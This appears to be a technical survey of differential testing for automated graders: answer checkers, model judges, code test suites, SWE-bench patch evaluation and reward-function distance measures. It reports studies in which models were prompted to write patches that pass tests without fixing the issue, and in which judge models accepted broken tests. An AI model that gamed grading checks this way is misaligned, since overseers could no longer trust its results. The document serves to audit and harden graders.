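The checker accepts an answer that is too large by one if the reference r satisfies |r| ≥ 10,000. With a reference of 10,000, it accepts 10,001, which is off by exactly 0.01%, but with a reference of 9,999, it rejects 10,000, which is off by slightly more. If the reference is two million, it accepts any answer within 200 of it.

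Xin's results match this arithmetic exactly. The cascade graded 1,287 answers that were off by one. It accepted none of the 1,081 with references below 10,000 and all 206 with references of 10,000 or more. The other three graders rejected all 1,287. Over the whole set, the cascade's false-positive rate is 16.0%, but that rate depends only on the share of references that were 10,000 or more.

A comparison on small answers would never find this fault. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics contest often used as a benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A tester could compare the cascade with an exact integer check on a million AIME responses and never see the cascade accept an off-by-one answer. The fault would then appear during training on word problems about populations or prices.

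Even with large reference answers, comparing two graders exposes the fault only if some response is wrong by a small enough amount and the second grader uses a different tolerance. If both graders used a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ copied from the same example, they would both accept 10,001 when the reference answer is 10,000. Adding 1 to a large reference answer and submitting the result exposes the fault with one grader and one input.

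An absolute tolerance, by contrast, can be too loose for small values. A checker that accepts any difference up to 10⁻⁴ will accept 0.00009 for 0.00002, although one is more than four times the other. The reference answers in a test should therefore range from very small to very large. The right fix again depends on the contract. An answer of 10,001 is wrong if the question asks for the number of ways to arrange some objects, but it may be acceptable for a distance in metres. A checker could handle both cases by comparing counts exactly and allowing a tolerance only for measured or rounded quantities.

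### Rules and language models make opposite errors

When rule-based checkers make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers. Huang and colleagues measured precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, and recall, the share of correct responses that the checker accepts. All three rule-based checkers had a precision of at least 0.99 on the four mathematics datasets. Their recall was between 0.78 and 0.95 on those datasets, and between 0.35 and 0.58 on a dataset of general science questions.

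The verdicts treated as correct in this study came from GPT-4o, which compared each response with the answer key. GPT-4o agreed closely with two human annotators on 1,000 examples, so the general pattern is probably sound. But if GPT-4o wrongly accepted a response, a rule-based checker that correctly rejected it would be marked wrong. An error in the answer key would cause both to misjudge responses.

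A language model can recognise that 45° equals π/4 without anyone writing a rule for it, but it can also accept answers that any rule would reject. Huang and colleagues gave model-based graders deliberately worthless answers to 471 problems, including empty symbols such as a single opening brace. Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted 29.7% of the empty symbols. Greater size did not reliably prevent this. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B accepted 0.4%, but Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which is the same size but specialised in mathematics, accepted 18.9%. The two versions of xVerify, a grader that gives its verdict without writing any reasoning first, each accepted 0.2%.

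A rule-based checker and a language model make a better pair than two language models, whose errors tend to overlap. A string or symbolic comparison will not accept an opening brace as a match for 1/2, and a language model is unlikely to misjudge an answer because of a full stop.

The errors still have to be sorted out. Gupta and Joshi report the rates that Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. Suppose both graders mark 1,000 responses, half of them correct, and their errors on correct responses are independent. The expected results are:

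| | Model accepts | Model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Rule accepts | 375 correct | 73 correct |
| Rule rejects | 44 correct, 168 wrong | 8 correct, 332 wrong |

The graders disagree on 285 responses. In 44 of these, the rule-based checker rejected a correct answer, and in the other 241 the model is wrong. The responses that only the model accepts include both false negatives from the rules and false positives from the model, so a tester has to read them to tell the two apart. False positives from the rules would appear among the responses that only the rules accept. There are none in this example, but the off-by-one answers that Xin's cascade accepted would appear there if the model distinguished 10,001 from 10,000.

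### Consulting a model only after a rejection

Running a language model on every response takes a lot of compute, and the rules are nearly always right when they accept one. Xu and colleagues therefore trained TinyV, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, to recheck only the responses that the rule-based checker Prime Verifier rejects. A rejected response receives the reward if TinyV accepts it.

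Xu and colleagues first measured how many of Prime Verifier's rejections were mistakes. A reasoning model wrote four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems, and Prime Verifier rejected about 226,000 of the responses that contained a boxed answer. Two larger language models then re-examined the rejected responses and agreed that about 87,000 of them (38.5%) were correct. Xu and colleagues read 200 of those 87,000 themselves and found only one that was wrong.

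The 38.5% is the share of rejected responses that were correct, which can be much higher than the false-negative rate, the share of correct responses that the checker rejected. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 problems right, and the checker rejects 63 of those correct answers along with all 100 wrong ones. Then 39% of the rejections are mistakes, but the false-negative rate is only 7%. Xin calls the rejection rates in the metamorphic tests a lower bound on the 38% figure, but that doesn't follow because the two have different denominators.

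Using TinyV in training added 6% overhead. A 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 51.8% with Prime Verifier alone to 54.5%. Nearly all of that gain came from one benchmark, which Xu and colleagues built from questions whose answers are hard to check and graded with language models. The average gain on the other three was 0.2 points. Prime Verifier graded those three, so it may have rejected some of the answers that TinyV had taught the model to give.

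The combined grader accepts a response if either the rules or the model accepts it. It can only reduce the rules' false negatives, because a correct response fails only if both reject it. However, it keeps all of the rules' false positives and adds the model's own. At the MATH-500 rates in the table above, running the model on every response the rules reject would cut false negatives from 52 to 8 and raise false positives from 0 to 168.

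That model was unusually lenient, and a better one accepts far fewer wrong responses. On the hardest of Huang and colleagues' mathematics datasets, Math-Verify alone accepted 87.7% of correct responses, and 1.2% of the responses it accepted were wrong. Adding a small general-purpose reasoning model raised these figures to 90.3% and 4.6%. A model of similar size trained to check answers did better, with 97.6% and 2.0%. Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has reported TinyV's false-positive rate.

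Rules can also appear to have perfect precision when only their rejections are checked. *StudyBench* (2026), a benchmark of problems based on textbooks, applies rules first and sends the rejections to a language model. In one test of 6,720 judgements, the rules accepted 739, and the model accepted 1,753 of the 5,981 they had rejected. The paper reports a precision of 1 for the rules, but it assumes that the model would have accepted all 739 without running the model on them. Cai and colleagues likewise count every acceptance by the rules as correct when they use a model to estimate the false-negative rate during training. Neither procedure would detect a rule-based checker that accepted 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000.

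*AutoVerifier* instead consults the model only when all of its rules, which can accept, reject or abstain, have abstained. This avoids model calls on clear rejections, but it leaves the rules' wrong acceptances and wrong rejections unexamined, so its safety depends on the rules abstaining on any answer they can't judge reliably.

*DISCERN* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do scientific work, has a language model independently regrade the work whether or not the deterministic grader passed it. A person settles every disagreement by comparing the model's stated reason with the rubric, because the model sometimes invents requirements that aren't in the rubric. This is full differential testing because it can find both wrong passes and wrong failures.

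Regrading everything this way may take too much compute during training. A team can instead send the model a random sample of the responses that the rules accepted. At the MATH-500 rates, the model would reject about 16 of every 100 even if the rules had made no mistakes, so someone reviewing the rejections would mostly find the model's errors. Meaning-changing rewrites also test whether the rules accept wrong answers and don't require that review, but they catch only the wrong answers that someone has thought to construct.

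## Test suites that grade programs

An answer checker compares one answer with a key, but a correct program must give the right output for every input it might receive. A test suite runs the program on a small selection of those inputs and compares each output with the expected one.

Suppose a program must decide whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 wasn't. A suite that tests only 2023 and 2024 is weak, because it accepts a program that ignores the exception. A suite that expects "yes" for 1900 contains a wrong test and rejects every correct program.

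### Finding weak tests and wrong tests

To find weak tests, a tester takes several programs that pass the suite and runs them on new inputs. If two of them give different outputs for the same input, the suite has accepted at least one wrong program. To find wrong tests, the tester runs each test on programs already known to be correct or incorrect. If a correct program fails a test, the test is wrong. If every incorrect program passes it, the test may be right, but it doesn't help distinguish these programs from correct ones.

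Neither comparison reveals a mistake that all the programs share, including the ones assumed to be correct.

### EvalPlus and the reference solutions

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Liu, Xia and colleagues looked for weak tests in HumanEval, whose 164 tasks have 9.6 tests each on average. Their tool, EvalPlus, first has ChatGPT read a task's reference solution and write about 30 inputs. It then makes about a thousand more by changing inputs slightly, such as by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. For 83 of the tasks, the researchers wrote a contract in code, such as a requirement that n be positive, and EvalPlus discards inputs that violate it. EvalPlus runs both the reference solution and the program under test on the remaining inputs and counts any difference in output as a failure. The extended benchmark has 764 tests per task.

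One task asks for the sorted, unique elements that two lists have in common. ChatGPT wrote a program that sorts the elements and then converts them to a set, which doesn't preserve their order. The elements happened to come out in order on the original test inputs, but not on a new input in which both lists were 6, 8, 1.

GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% on the original tests to 76.2% on the new ones, a drop of 20 tasks. Some rankings changed too. ChatGPT scored 73.2% on the original tests, level with the open model WizardCoder-CodeLlama and ahead of another open model, Phind-CodeLlama. On the new tests it scored 63.4%, two tasks behind WizardCoder-CodeLlama and six behind Phind-CodeLlama.

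Liu and colleagues also looked for a smaller set of tests that would catch almost as many wrong programs. Tests chosen to run every branch of the reference solution lowered GPT-4's score only to 86.0%, while a set of about 14 tests per task, chosen because they had rejected wrong programs from other models, lowered it to 78.7%. So some models' mistakes are a good guide to another's, as we would expect if the same inputs are hard for all of them.

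When a reference solution serves as the oracle, its faults produce false negatives, in which correct programs fail. Liu and colleagues therefore rewrote HumanEval's reference solutions, compared them with the originals, and found that 18 of the originals (11%) were faulty. Ten had wrong logic, five mishandled edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. In a function that checks dates, a missing pair of brackets made the reference solution reject the 31st of every month. None of the original tests exposed this, but a correct program would have failed a test using the date 31 December 1999 if the old reference had been the oracle.

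### Comparing patches with the developers' fix

In SWE-bench, a model must fix a reported issue in an existing Python project by writing a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The project's developers have already fixed each issue, so their patch can serve as a reference. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people have screened for quality.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 patches that came from three coding tools and had passed SWE-bench's tests. The benchmark ran only the test files that the developers had changed when they fixed the issue. Sixty-eight of the patches (7.8%) failed when run against all of their project's tests.

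The researchers then built PatchDiff, which searches for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It runs the existing tests to find functions that the tests call directly and that depend on the patched code. For up to ten of these functions, it gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for tests that distinguish the patches. It runs each candidate test 20 times with each patch and discards those with unstable results.

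For example, when automatic evaluation was off, the algebra library SymPy wrongly rejected ordinary points with an error about imaginary coordinates. The developers corrected the check for imaginary coordinates, while one tool's patch skipped it whenever automatic evaluation was off. Both patches accept ordinary points, so both passed the benchmark. PatchDiff generated a test that creates a point with an imaginary coordinate. The developers' version raises the required error, but the tool's version accepts the point.

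PatchDiff found a difference for 260 patches (29.6%). The researchers compared it with two general test generators on 133 patches. PatchDiff found differences in 56 of these and the generators found none, partly because technical failures left the generators with tests for only 3 and 40 patches.

Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide on the other 51 because the issues didn't specify the behaviour in question. One of these 51 patches fixed an error that occurred when saving a plot to a file. The developers' patch fixed the same error, but it also kept the plot's drawing canvas accessible after loading, which the issue hadn't asked for.

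The share of differences that were real errors is therefore between 29% and 95%, depending on the undecided cases. Counting only the definite errors, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of the passing patches were wrong, which inflated the tools' scores by about six percentage points. Removing all 260 patches would cut one tool's lead over another from 7.2 points to 2.2, but would also penalise patches that may be correct.

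### Patches written to be wrong

Those patches came from tools that were trying to fix the issue. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models for patches that would pass the tests without fixing the issue. The models saw the issue, the tests and the start of the developers' patch. On 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (22.4%), a patch from Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests but behaved differently from the developers' patch. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. The rate therefore depends on the model writing the patches as well as on the tests.

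An earlier version of the study gave 28.6% for Sonnet 4 because it counted three more tasks whose supposedly wrong patches were the developers' fix, copied or trivially reworded. Such matches are more common when the attacker can't see the developers' patch. When Rajan withheld it from Sonnet 5.5, 31% of the model's passing patches matched it.

Rajan compared the remaining patches using a script, written by another model, that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marks those that the issue describes. The rates fall to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5 when only differences on the marked inputs are counted. These lower rates are better evidence of error because the issue contains some information about the correct behaviour on those inputs. All 49 tasks come from two projects, so the rates may not hold for the whole benchmark.

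Rajan made the same comparison for 873 patches in a coding agent's training data, all of which had passed their tests. Of these, 530 behaved differently from the reference fix on some input, and 169 did so on an input that the issue describes. A model reviewing the 169 judged 60 wrong (6.9% of all patches), 91 harmless and 18 unclear. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did.

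A second model reviewed the 169 patches without seeing the first model's verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 patches that the first had marked as wrong, and marked another 32 as wrong. The two reviewers therefore disagreed on 36 patches, so at least one of them misjudged 18 or more. Both reviewers were Claude models, and no person labelled the patches.

Deliberately wrong outputs can also expose loose graders without an attacker. For 40 scientific tasks, Rajan corrupted the reference solution's output files, for example by scaling numbers, shuffling rows or deleting values. Five of the 40 graders accepted a clearly wrong output, although one-shot attacks had beaten none of the five. An attacker looks for a shortcut to a passing result, and may never submit an output whose only error is that its values are a third too large.

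*SWE-Proof* (2026) uses machine-checked proofs to check code against a formal specification, so its checks aren't limited to sampled inputs. The benchmark's hidden tests missed around a quarter of the defects that the proofs caught. But the proofs depend on a correct specification, and the specifications that coding agents wrote left out part of the required behaviour.

### Comparing code before and after a fix

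SWE-bench chooses its most important tests by comparing two versions of the project and selecting tests that fail on the old code but pass once the developers' patch is in place. This works if the whole patch concerns the issue, but developers sometimes include other work. In another training set, Rajan found two tasks whose tests checked only the unrelated work, so a patch that ignored the issue earned full reward.

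The same comparison could grade a model that looks for bugs. The model submits an input, and the grader accepts it if the old code fails on it and the patched code doesn't. Nobody has to describe the bug, but the grades are reliable only if the patch fixes the bug completely and changes nothing else. If the fix is incomplete, both versions may fail on an input that triggers the bug, and the grader rejects it. The grader also rejects an input that triggers a second real bug that nobody has fixed yet. If the patch also changes unrelated behaviour, the grader may accept an input that depends on that behaviour and doesn't trigger the bug.

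A cruder grader checks only that a fix stops the crash. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) had GPT-4o write patches for crashes in an operating system's central program, which is also called a kernel but is unrelated to the GPU kernels mentioned earlier. The researchers read 31 patches that prevented the crash and judged that 14 were wrong, seven changed the right functions without properly addressing the cause, and only ten were plausibly correct. They relied on similarity to the developers' patch, so they may have marked some valid alternatives as wrong. Even so, a crash-only grader is clearly weak, because it would accept a patch that just disables the crashing feature.

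### Tests that reject correct programs

OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks on which models had performed inconsistently. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that each task received at least six reviews from experienced engineers. According to Rajan, at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. This figure doesn't apply to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, because OpenAI chose ones that were likely to have problems. Rajan also cites an OpenAI estimate that about 30% of the tasks in a related benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken.

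*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a more execution-based audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks. Suppose an issue asks for an error when a number is negative, but the test also checks the exact wording of the error message. A language model writes a patch that raises the error with different wording, and the auditors run the tests on it. If the patch fails, it is a concrete example of a program that the test rejects.

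The audit used one Claude model and one GPT model and found such tests in 1,091 of 2,265 tasks. Both models upheld the finding in 963 of these. Running the test proves that it rejects the alternative patch, but whether the patch is a reasonable solution depends on the models' judgement.

The auditors usually repaired a task by adding the missing requirement to its description and left the tests unchanged. A test can fairly check the wording of a message if the description specifies it. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed all the checks, which included one for descriptions that gave away the solution.

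*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) used a similar check on its repairs. A person or model implemented the edited instructions blind, and the project accepted the repair only if that implementation passed the hidden tests. The project repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks. A blind implementation is a good way to find tests that require something the instructions leave out, but it doesn't show whether the tests would catch a wrong patch. Rajan later attacked 100 of the 642 remaining tasks, and the tests for 23 of them accepted a wrong patch.

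Rerunning old patches on repaired tests separates the effect of the repair from differences between patches. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) gives two examples. In one, three patches met the stated requirement but failed because a test required a formatting choice from the reference patch. All three passed after the repair. In the other, an incomplete patch passed because the tests covered only some of the task's error types. After the repair, the same patch failed five of 74 checks, one for each type it had left out. These examples were hand-picked, but they show that a repair can raise or lower a score.

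Strengthening a weak test suite can also introduce wrong tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) has models write plausible but incorrect patches, then adds tests that reject them. Before using the new tests, *SWE-ABS* inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with added tests tied to particular behaviour of the reference patch (described in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*). Such a test can accept the reference patch and reject a wrong one, yet still reject a different correct patch. *SWE-ABS* revised or removed these tests.

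### Tests written by language models

A language model can write the inputs of a test suite, the expected outputs, or both. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write inputs for programming-contest problems and took the expected outputs from solutions that people had written. GPT-4o wrote some inputs directly. It also wrote programs to generate large random inputs, inputs for each possible kind of answer, and inputs designed to make slow or careless solutions fail.

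They checked the suites against official tests and verdicts from contest websites. The table shows results for programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model. Precision is again the share of accepted programs that are correct, and recall is the share of correct programs that the suite accepts.

| Test suite | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (earlier dataset) | 51.6% | 86.0% |
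| TACO (earlier dataset) | 61.0% | 79.0% |
| HardTestGen, inputs written directly by GPT-4o only | 42.4% | 92.3% |
| HardTestGen, all inputs | 79.2% | 91.7% |

With only the directly written inputs, more than half of the accepted programs were wrong. These inputs are usually small, so they rarely expose a program that is too slow. Slowness accounted for 30% of the wrong programs from the three models in the study. Adding the generated inputs nearly doubled precision and hardly changed recall. On the hardest problems, 44% of the programs the full suite accepted were still wrong.

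Precision also depends on where the programs come from. The same full suite had a precision of 93.2% on programs by GPT-4o, probably because more of those programs were correct.

Expected outputs are harder for a model to get right. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block the wrong patches found in the attack. Of the 105 tests that ran to a clear result, 65 failed on the developers' own patch, which is the 61.9% figure given at the start of the report. Some had simple bugs such as a wrong import path, and others asserted the opposite of the function's documented behaviour.

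Running a new test on the developers' patch catches these errors, but the test must also fail on the wrong patch it was meant to block. Rajan used a judge model to check whether each test did this. The model returned "yes" 92 times, and running the tests could settle 61 of those cases. The verdict was correct in 31. In 14 the test rejected the developers' patch, and in the other 16 it accepted both patches. In the run with the cleanest comparison, the judge model classified seven of eight weak tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

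The comparison code also had faults. One script read the wrong patches from a file that a later run had overwritten, so the model wrote tests for patches that were mostly different from the verified ones. Another applied whichever parts of a patch would fit, dropped the rest and ran the tests. Neither script raised an error. A team that compares programs automatically should make the run stop if a patch doesn't apply in full.

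Imperfect tests do less damage when a grader uses them only to rank programs. Suppose one of ten tests is wrong. A correct program passes nine, so a grader that requires all ten rejects it. But if the next-best program passes five, the correct one still ranks first. In *Scoring Verifiers*, Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of ranking on problems from HumanEval and MBPP. For each problem, they collected five programs, ranging from the reference solution to one that failed most or all of the official tests. They then had a language model write ten tests and ranked the programs by how many each passed.

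The best model in the study, o3-mini, ranked the correct program first on 88.2% of the HumanEval problems and 79.9% of the MBPP problems. More tests sometimes helped. DeepSeek-R1's score on HumanEval rose from 83.8% with ten tests to 91.6% with more, but its score on MBPP levelled off. The study deliberately used programs that were spread out in quality, so ranking them was easier than telling a correct program from one that fails only on century years.

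### Choosing programs by agreement

When there is no reference solution, some methods treat agreement as a sign of correctness. *CodeT* (2022) has a language model write many programs and many tests for the same task, then runs every program on every test. As *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) explains, CodeT groups programs that pass exactly the same tests. It ranks the groups by how well they do on the tests and how many programs they contain, then picks its answer from the top group.

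He and colleagues used agreement between programs to label the expected outputs for their contest problems. They ran up to eight human-written solutions on every input and accepted the outputs if two solutions agreed on more than 90% of them. This rule is fairly safe because the solutions came from collections of correct programs, but it would be much riskier with unverified ones. For example, a correct leap-year program and one that treats every fourth year as a leap year agree on 99.25% of years, since they differ on only three years in every 400. If the final suite keeps only the outputs on which the two agree, it leaves out years such as 1900, which are the only inputs that would expose the error.

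*Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DiffCodeGen, a more recent method that needs no tests. A model writes several programs, either by repeated sampling or in response to reworded prompts. DiffCodeGen picks one program and collects inputs for it with a fuzzer, a tool that keeps changing inputs to reach new parts of the code. It then runs all the programs on these inputs, sorts the programs into two clusters by behaviour, and returns the one at the centre of the larger cluster. The paper reports consistent improvements over its baselines for four language models.

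The method fails when most of the programs share a mistake. Suppose a model writes seven leap-year programs, and four of them treat every year divisible by four as a leap year. If the inputs don't include a year like 1900, all seven programs behave identically, and picking one at random gives a correct program three times in seven. If the inputs do include 1900, the four wrong programs form the larger cluster and the method picks one of them, so the better inputs reduce the chance of picking a correct program to zero.

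CodeT could fail in the same way, because the model that wrote the four wrong programs may also write tests that expect "yes" for 1900. The larger group would then also pass more tests. DiffCodeGen's result also depends on which program it gives the fuzzer. A program that ignores the exception has no separate code for century years, so nothing guides the fuzzer towards 1900.

Coding agents do share mistakes on this scale. More than a third of the launch-interceptor programs contained the circumcircle error. A tester who investigates the disagreement instead of counting votes only has to look up whether 1900 was a leap year. Adding a test with that answer to the suite is enough to reject all four wrong programs.

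## Reward functions that return numbers

A test suite either passes a program or fails it, so any difference between two suites' verdicts needs an explanation. In robotics and games, however, the reward function usually returns a number after every step. Two such functions can return different numbers on every step and still train a policy to behave identically. Comparing their raw outputs would then produce thousands of differences, none of them caused by a bug.

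### Scaling and shaping

In these tasks, the policy observes a state, such as the position of a robot's arm, and chooses an action that leads to a new state. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each transition from a state s to a next state s′ through an action a. Training maximises the return, a sum in which a discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

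Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the best policy stays the best. Potential-based shaping also leaves the best policy unchanged. Programmers use it to reward partial progress. They give each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping never changes which policies are optimal. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) that any other added term changes the optimal policies for some reward function in some environment.

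For example, suppose a corridor has states 0, 1 and 2, and the episode ends at the goal, state 2. The discount is 0.9 and the states' potentials are 0, 5 and 0. Reward A gives 1 for reaching the goal, and reward B adds potential-based shaping to A.

| Step | Reward A | Shaping term | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −4 |
| Return from state 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | | 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9 |

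The two functions disagree on both steps but give the same return. If the policy waits for one step in state 1 before moving on, both returns fall to 0.81. If it goes back to state 0 and starts again, both fall to 0.729. The returns match because the potentials of the intermediate states cancel along any path, leaving only those of the first and last states, which are both zero here.

Suppose a programmer makes a sign error, so that reward C gives −1 for reaching the goal. C matches A on the first step and differs by 2 on the second, whereas B differs from A by 4.5 and 5. Yet C is the harmful one, because in state 1 it gives 0 for staying put and −1 for reaching the goal, so the best policy never reaches the goal. In a corridor of 100 steps, C would match A on 99 of them. A tester who measured the average difference, or the share of matching outputs, would flag B and accept C.

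*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme version of this. Multiplying a reward function by a tiny number ε, and separately by −ε, produces two functions whose outputs can be arbitrarily close but which rank policies in opposite orders.

### The EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to ignore scaling and shaping. It first converts each reward function to a canonical form:

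C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here the tester draws the states S and S′ and the action A independently at random, and E is the average over these draws. Raising the potential of s lowers both the reward for the transition and the average reward for leaving s by the same amount. The formula subtracts that average, so the two effects cancel. The term for s′ works the same way, and the last term removes any constant the function adds to every reward.

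In the corridor, suppose all nine pairs of states are equally likely and A gives a reward of 1 for the step from 1 to 2 and 0 for every other pair. The average reward for leaving state 1 is then 1/3, and the average over all pairs is 1/9. For the step from 0 to 1, the canonical value of A is 0 + 0.9 × 1/3 − 0 − 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The same calculation for B gives 4.5 − 2.85 − 1.5 + 0.05, which is also 0.2. For the step from 1 to 2, the canonical values of A and B are both about 0.57. The values of C for these two steps are −0.2 and about −0.57.

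EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical forms over a sample of transitions, and converts it to a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Positive scaling doesn't affect a correlation. The distance is 0 for equivalent functions, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. B is therefore at distance 0 from A, and C is at distance 1.

Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits the harm from training on one function when another is correct. If π_A and π_B are the best policies for the two functions, the return that π_B loses under reward A is at most

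16K‖R_A‖₂ × distance / (1 − γ)

where ‖R_A‖₂ measures the size of the rewards. K depends on the sample of transitions. No transition may be more than K times as likely under either of the best policies as it is in the sample. With a uniform sample, K can be as high as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For a grid with 100 cells and four actions, that is 40,000. The theorem therefore shows that the loss disappears as the distance approaches zero, but it rarely gives a useful figure for a distance that someone has measured.

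The experiments give better evidence that EPIC is useful in practice. In a task where an agent moves along a line towards a target, EPIC put equivalent pairs of reward functions less than 0.001 apart. Correlating the returns of whole episodes put one such pair 0.56 apart, because the episodes started in different states and shaping changes the return by a different amount for each starting state.

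In a second task, an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues measured the distance from the true reward to four learned rewards, using transitions from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two. They also trained new policies on each reward. A policy trained on the true reward had a return of −5.19 (closer to zero is better).

| Reward function | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert policy | Distance, mixture | Return of trained policy |
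|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

For the four learned rewards, the distances predict which ones train good policies, whichever sample the tester uses. This held after the researchers moved the wall. Gleave and colleagues built the fifth function, Mirage, to defeat the method. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than reaching the goal does. The random policy rarely visits that spot and the expert almost never does, so both samples make Mirage look better than any learned reward. The mixture visits it often enough to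 reveal the difference. A tester comparing two reward functions therefore needs transitions from several kinds of behaviour, including bad behaviour.

Training a policy on each function and comparing the results is slower and can miss real differences. In a small grid, Gleave and colleagues compared two functions that have the same best policy if every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, one of them makes it worthwhile to detour around a cliff that carries a penalty. A tester who trained policies only without slipping could conclude that the functions are equivalent, even though the EPIC distance between them is 0.27.

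### DARD and STARC

Computing the canonical form requires rewards for transitions that can't happen. In the corridor, the nine pairs include a jump from state 0 to the goal. For a robot, the impossible transitions include teleporting across a room. A learned reward function has no data about teleporting, so its output there may be arbitrary. A reward function written as code can have a similar problem. If it computes speed as distance divided by the length of a time step, a teleporting robot will appear to move extremely fast, and a penalty on speed could dominate the average.

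Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, address this with the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). It keeps the correlation step but draws next states from a model of the environment:

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state the agent could reach from s, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. Some transitions in the last term are still impossible, but they are much closer to real ones.

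In one test, a function returned a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and random noise on impossible ones. Policies trained on it performed well. DARD put it at a distance of 0 from the true reward, while EPIC put it at about 0.6. In a robot-arm task, Wulfe and colleagues compared a reward learned from labels, whose policy scored 82.3, with one learned from preferences, whose policy scored 32.8. With transitions from a random policy, EPIC put the preference-based reward closer to the true reward (0.165, against 0.182 for the label-based one). DARD ranked the two correctly, but by a narrow margin (0.064 against 0.050). DARD works poorly when neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, as when a robot moves in tiny steps and earns more the closer it gets to a target.

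Skalse and colleagues define a family of distances called Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC). These also ignore differences in how a function pays for the random outcomes of an action. Suppose an action wins or loses with equal probability. One function pays 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and another pays 0.5 for both. Every policy has the same expected return under either function, so the difference can't affect training in that environment. One STARC distance removes it, along with any shaping, by computing

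E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ is the random next state and V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy. The result is then divided by a measure of its size before the distance is taken.

The three methods differ most in what their designers and critics have proved about them. Skalse and colleagues measure regret as the return lost under one reward function when switching to a policy the other function ranks at least as high. They divide this loss by the gap between the best and worst possible returns.

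| Distance | Ignores shaping | Small distance guarantees low regret | Zero whenever the functions rank all policies the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | yes | no, only the weaker bound above | no |
| DARD | yes | nobody has proved it | no |
| STARC | yes | yes | yes |

The last column is especially useful in differential testing because if the STARC distance between two reward functions is above zero, they rank some pair of policies differently, and the tester has found a real disagreement. The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions.

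Skalse and colleagues compared the methods on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance of the same type. But when they estimated a STARC distance from samples in a robot-arm task, they got about 0.90 for a function that differed from the true reward only by shaping, when the correct distance was 0. The distance for the exact negative of the true reward was 1.71. The ordering was right, but a tester who treated every distance above zero as a bug would have wrongly flagged the shaped function.

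Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that finding the value function V can take about as much computation as training a policy, which these methods were supposed to avoid. Their successor to EPIC, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, is for cases where rewards are recorded for only a small share of the possible transitions. A grid of 100 cells has at least 10,000 possible pairs of states, but an agent that moves one cell at a time covers fewer than 400 transitions. The new method adds more averages to the canonical form so that it depends less on the missing transitions. Missing transitions are probably a smaller problem for code, since a tester can run it on any transition, including ones nobody recorded.

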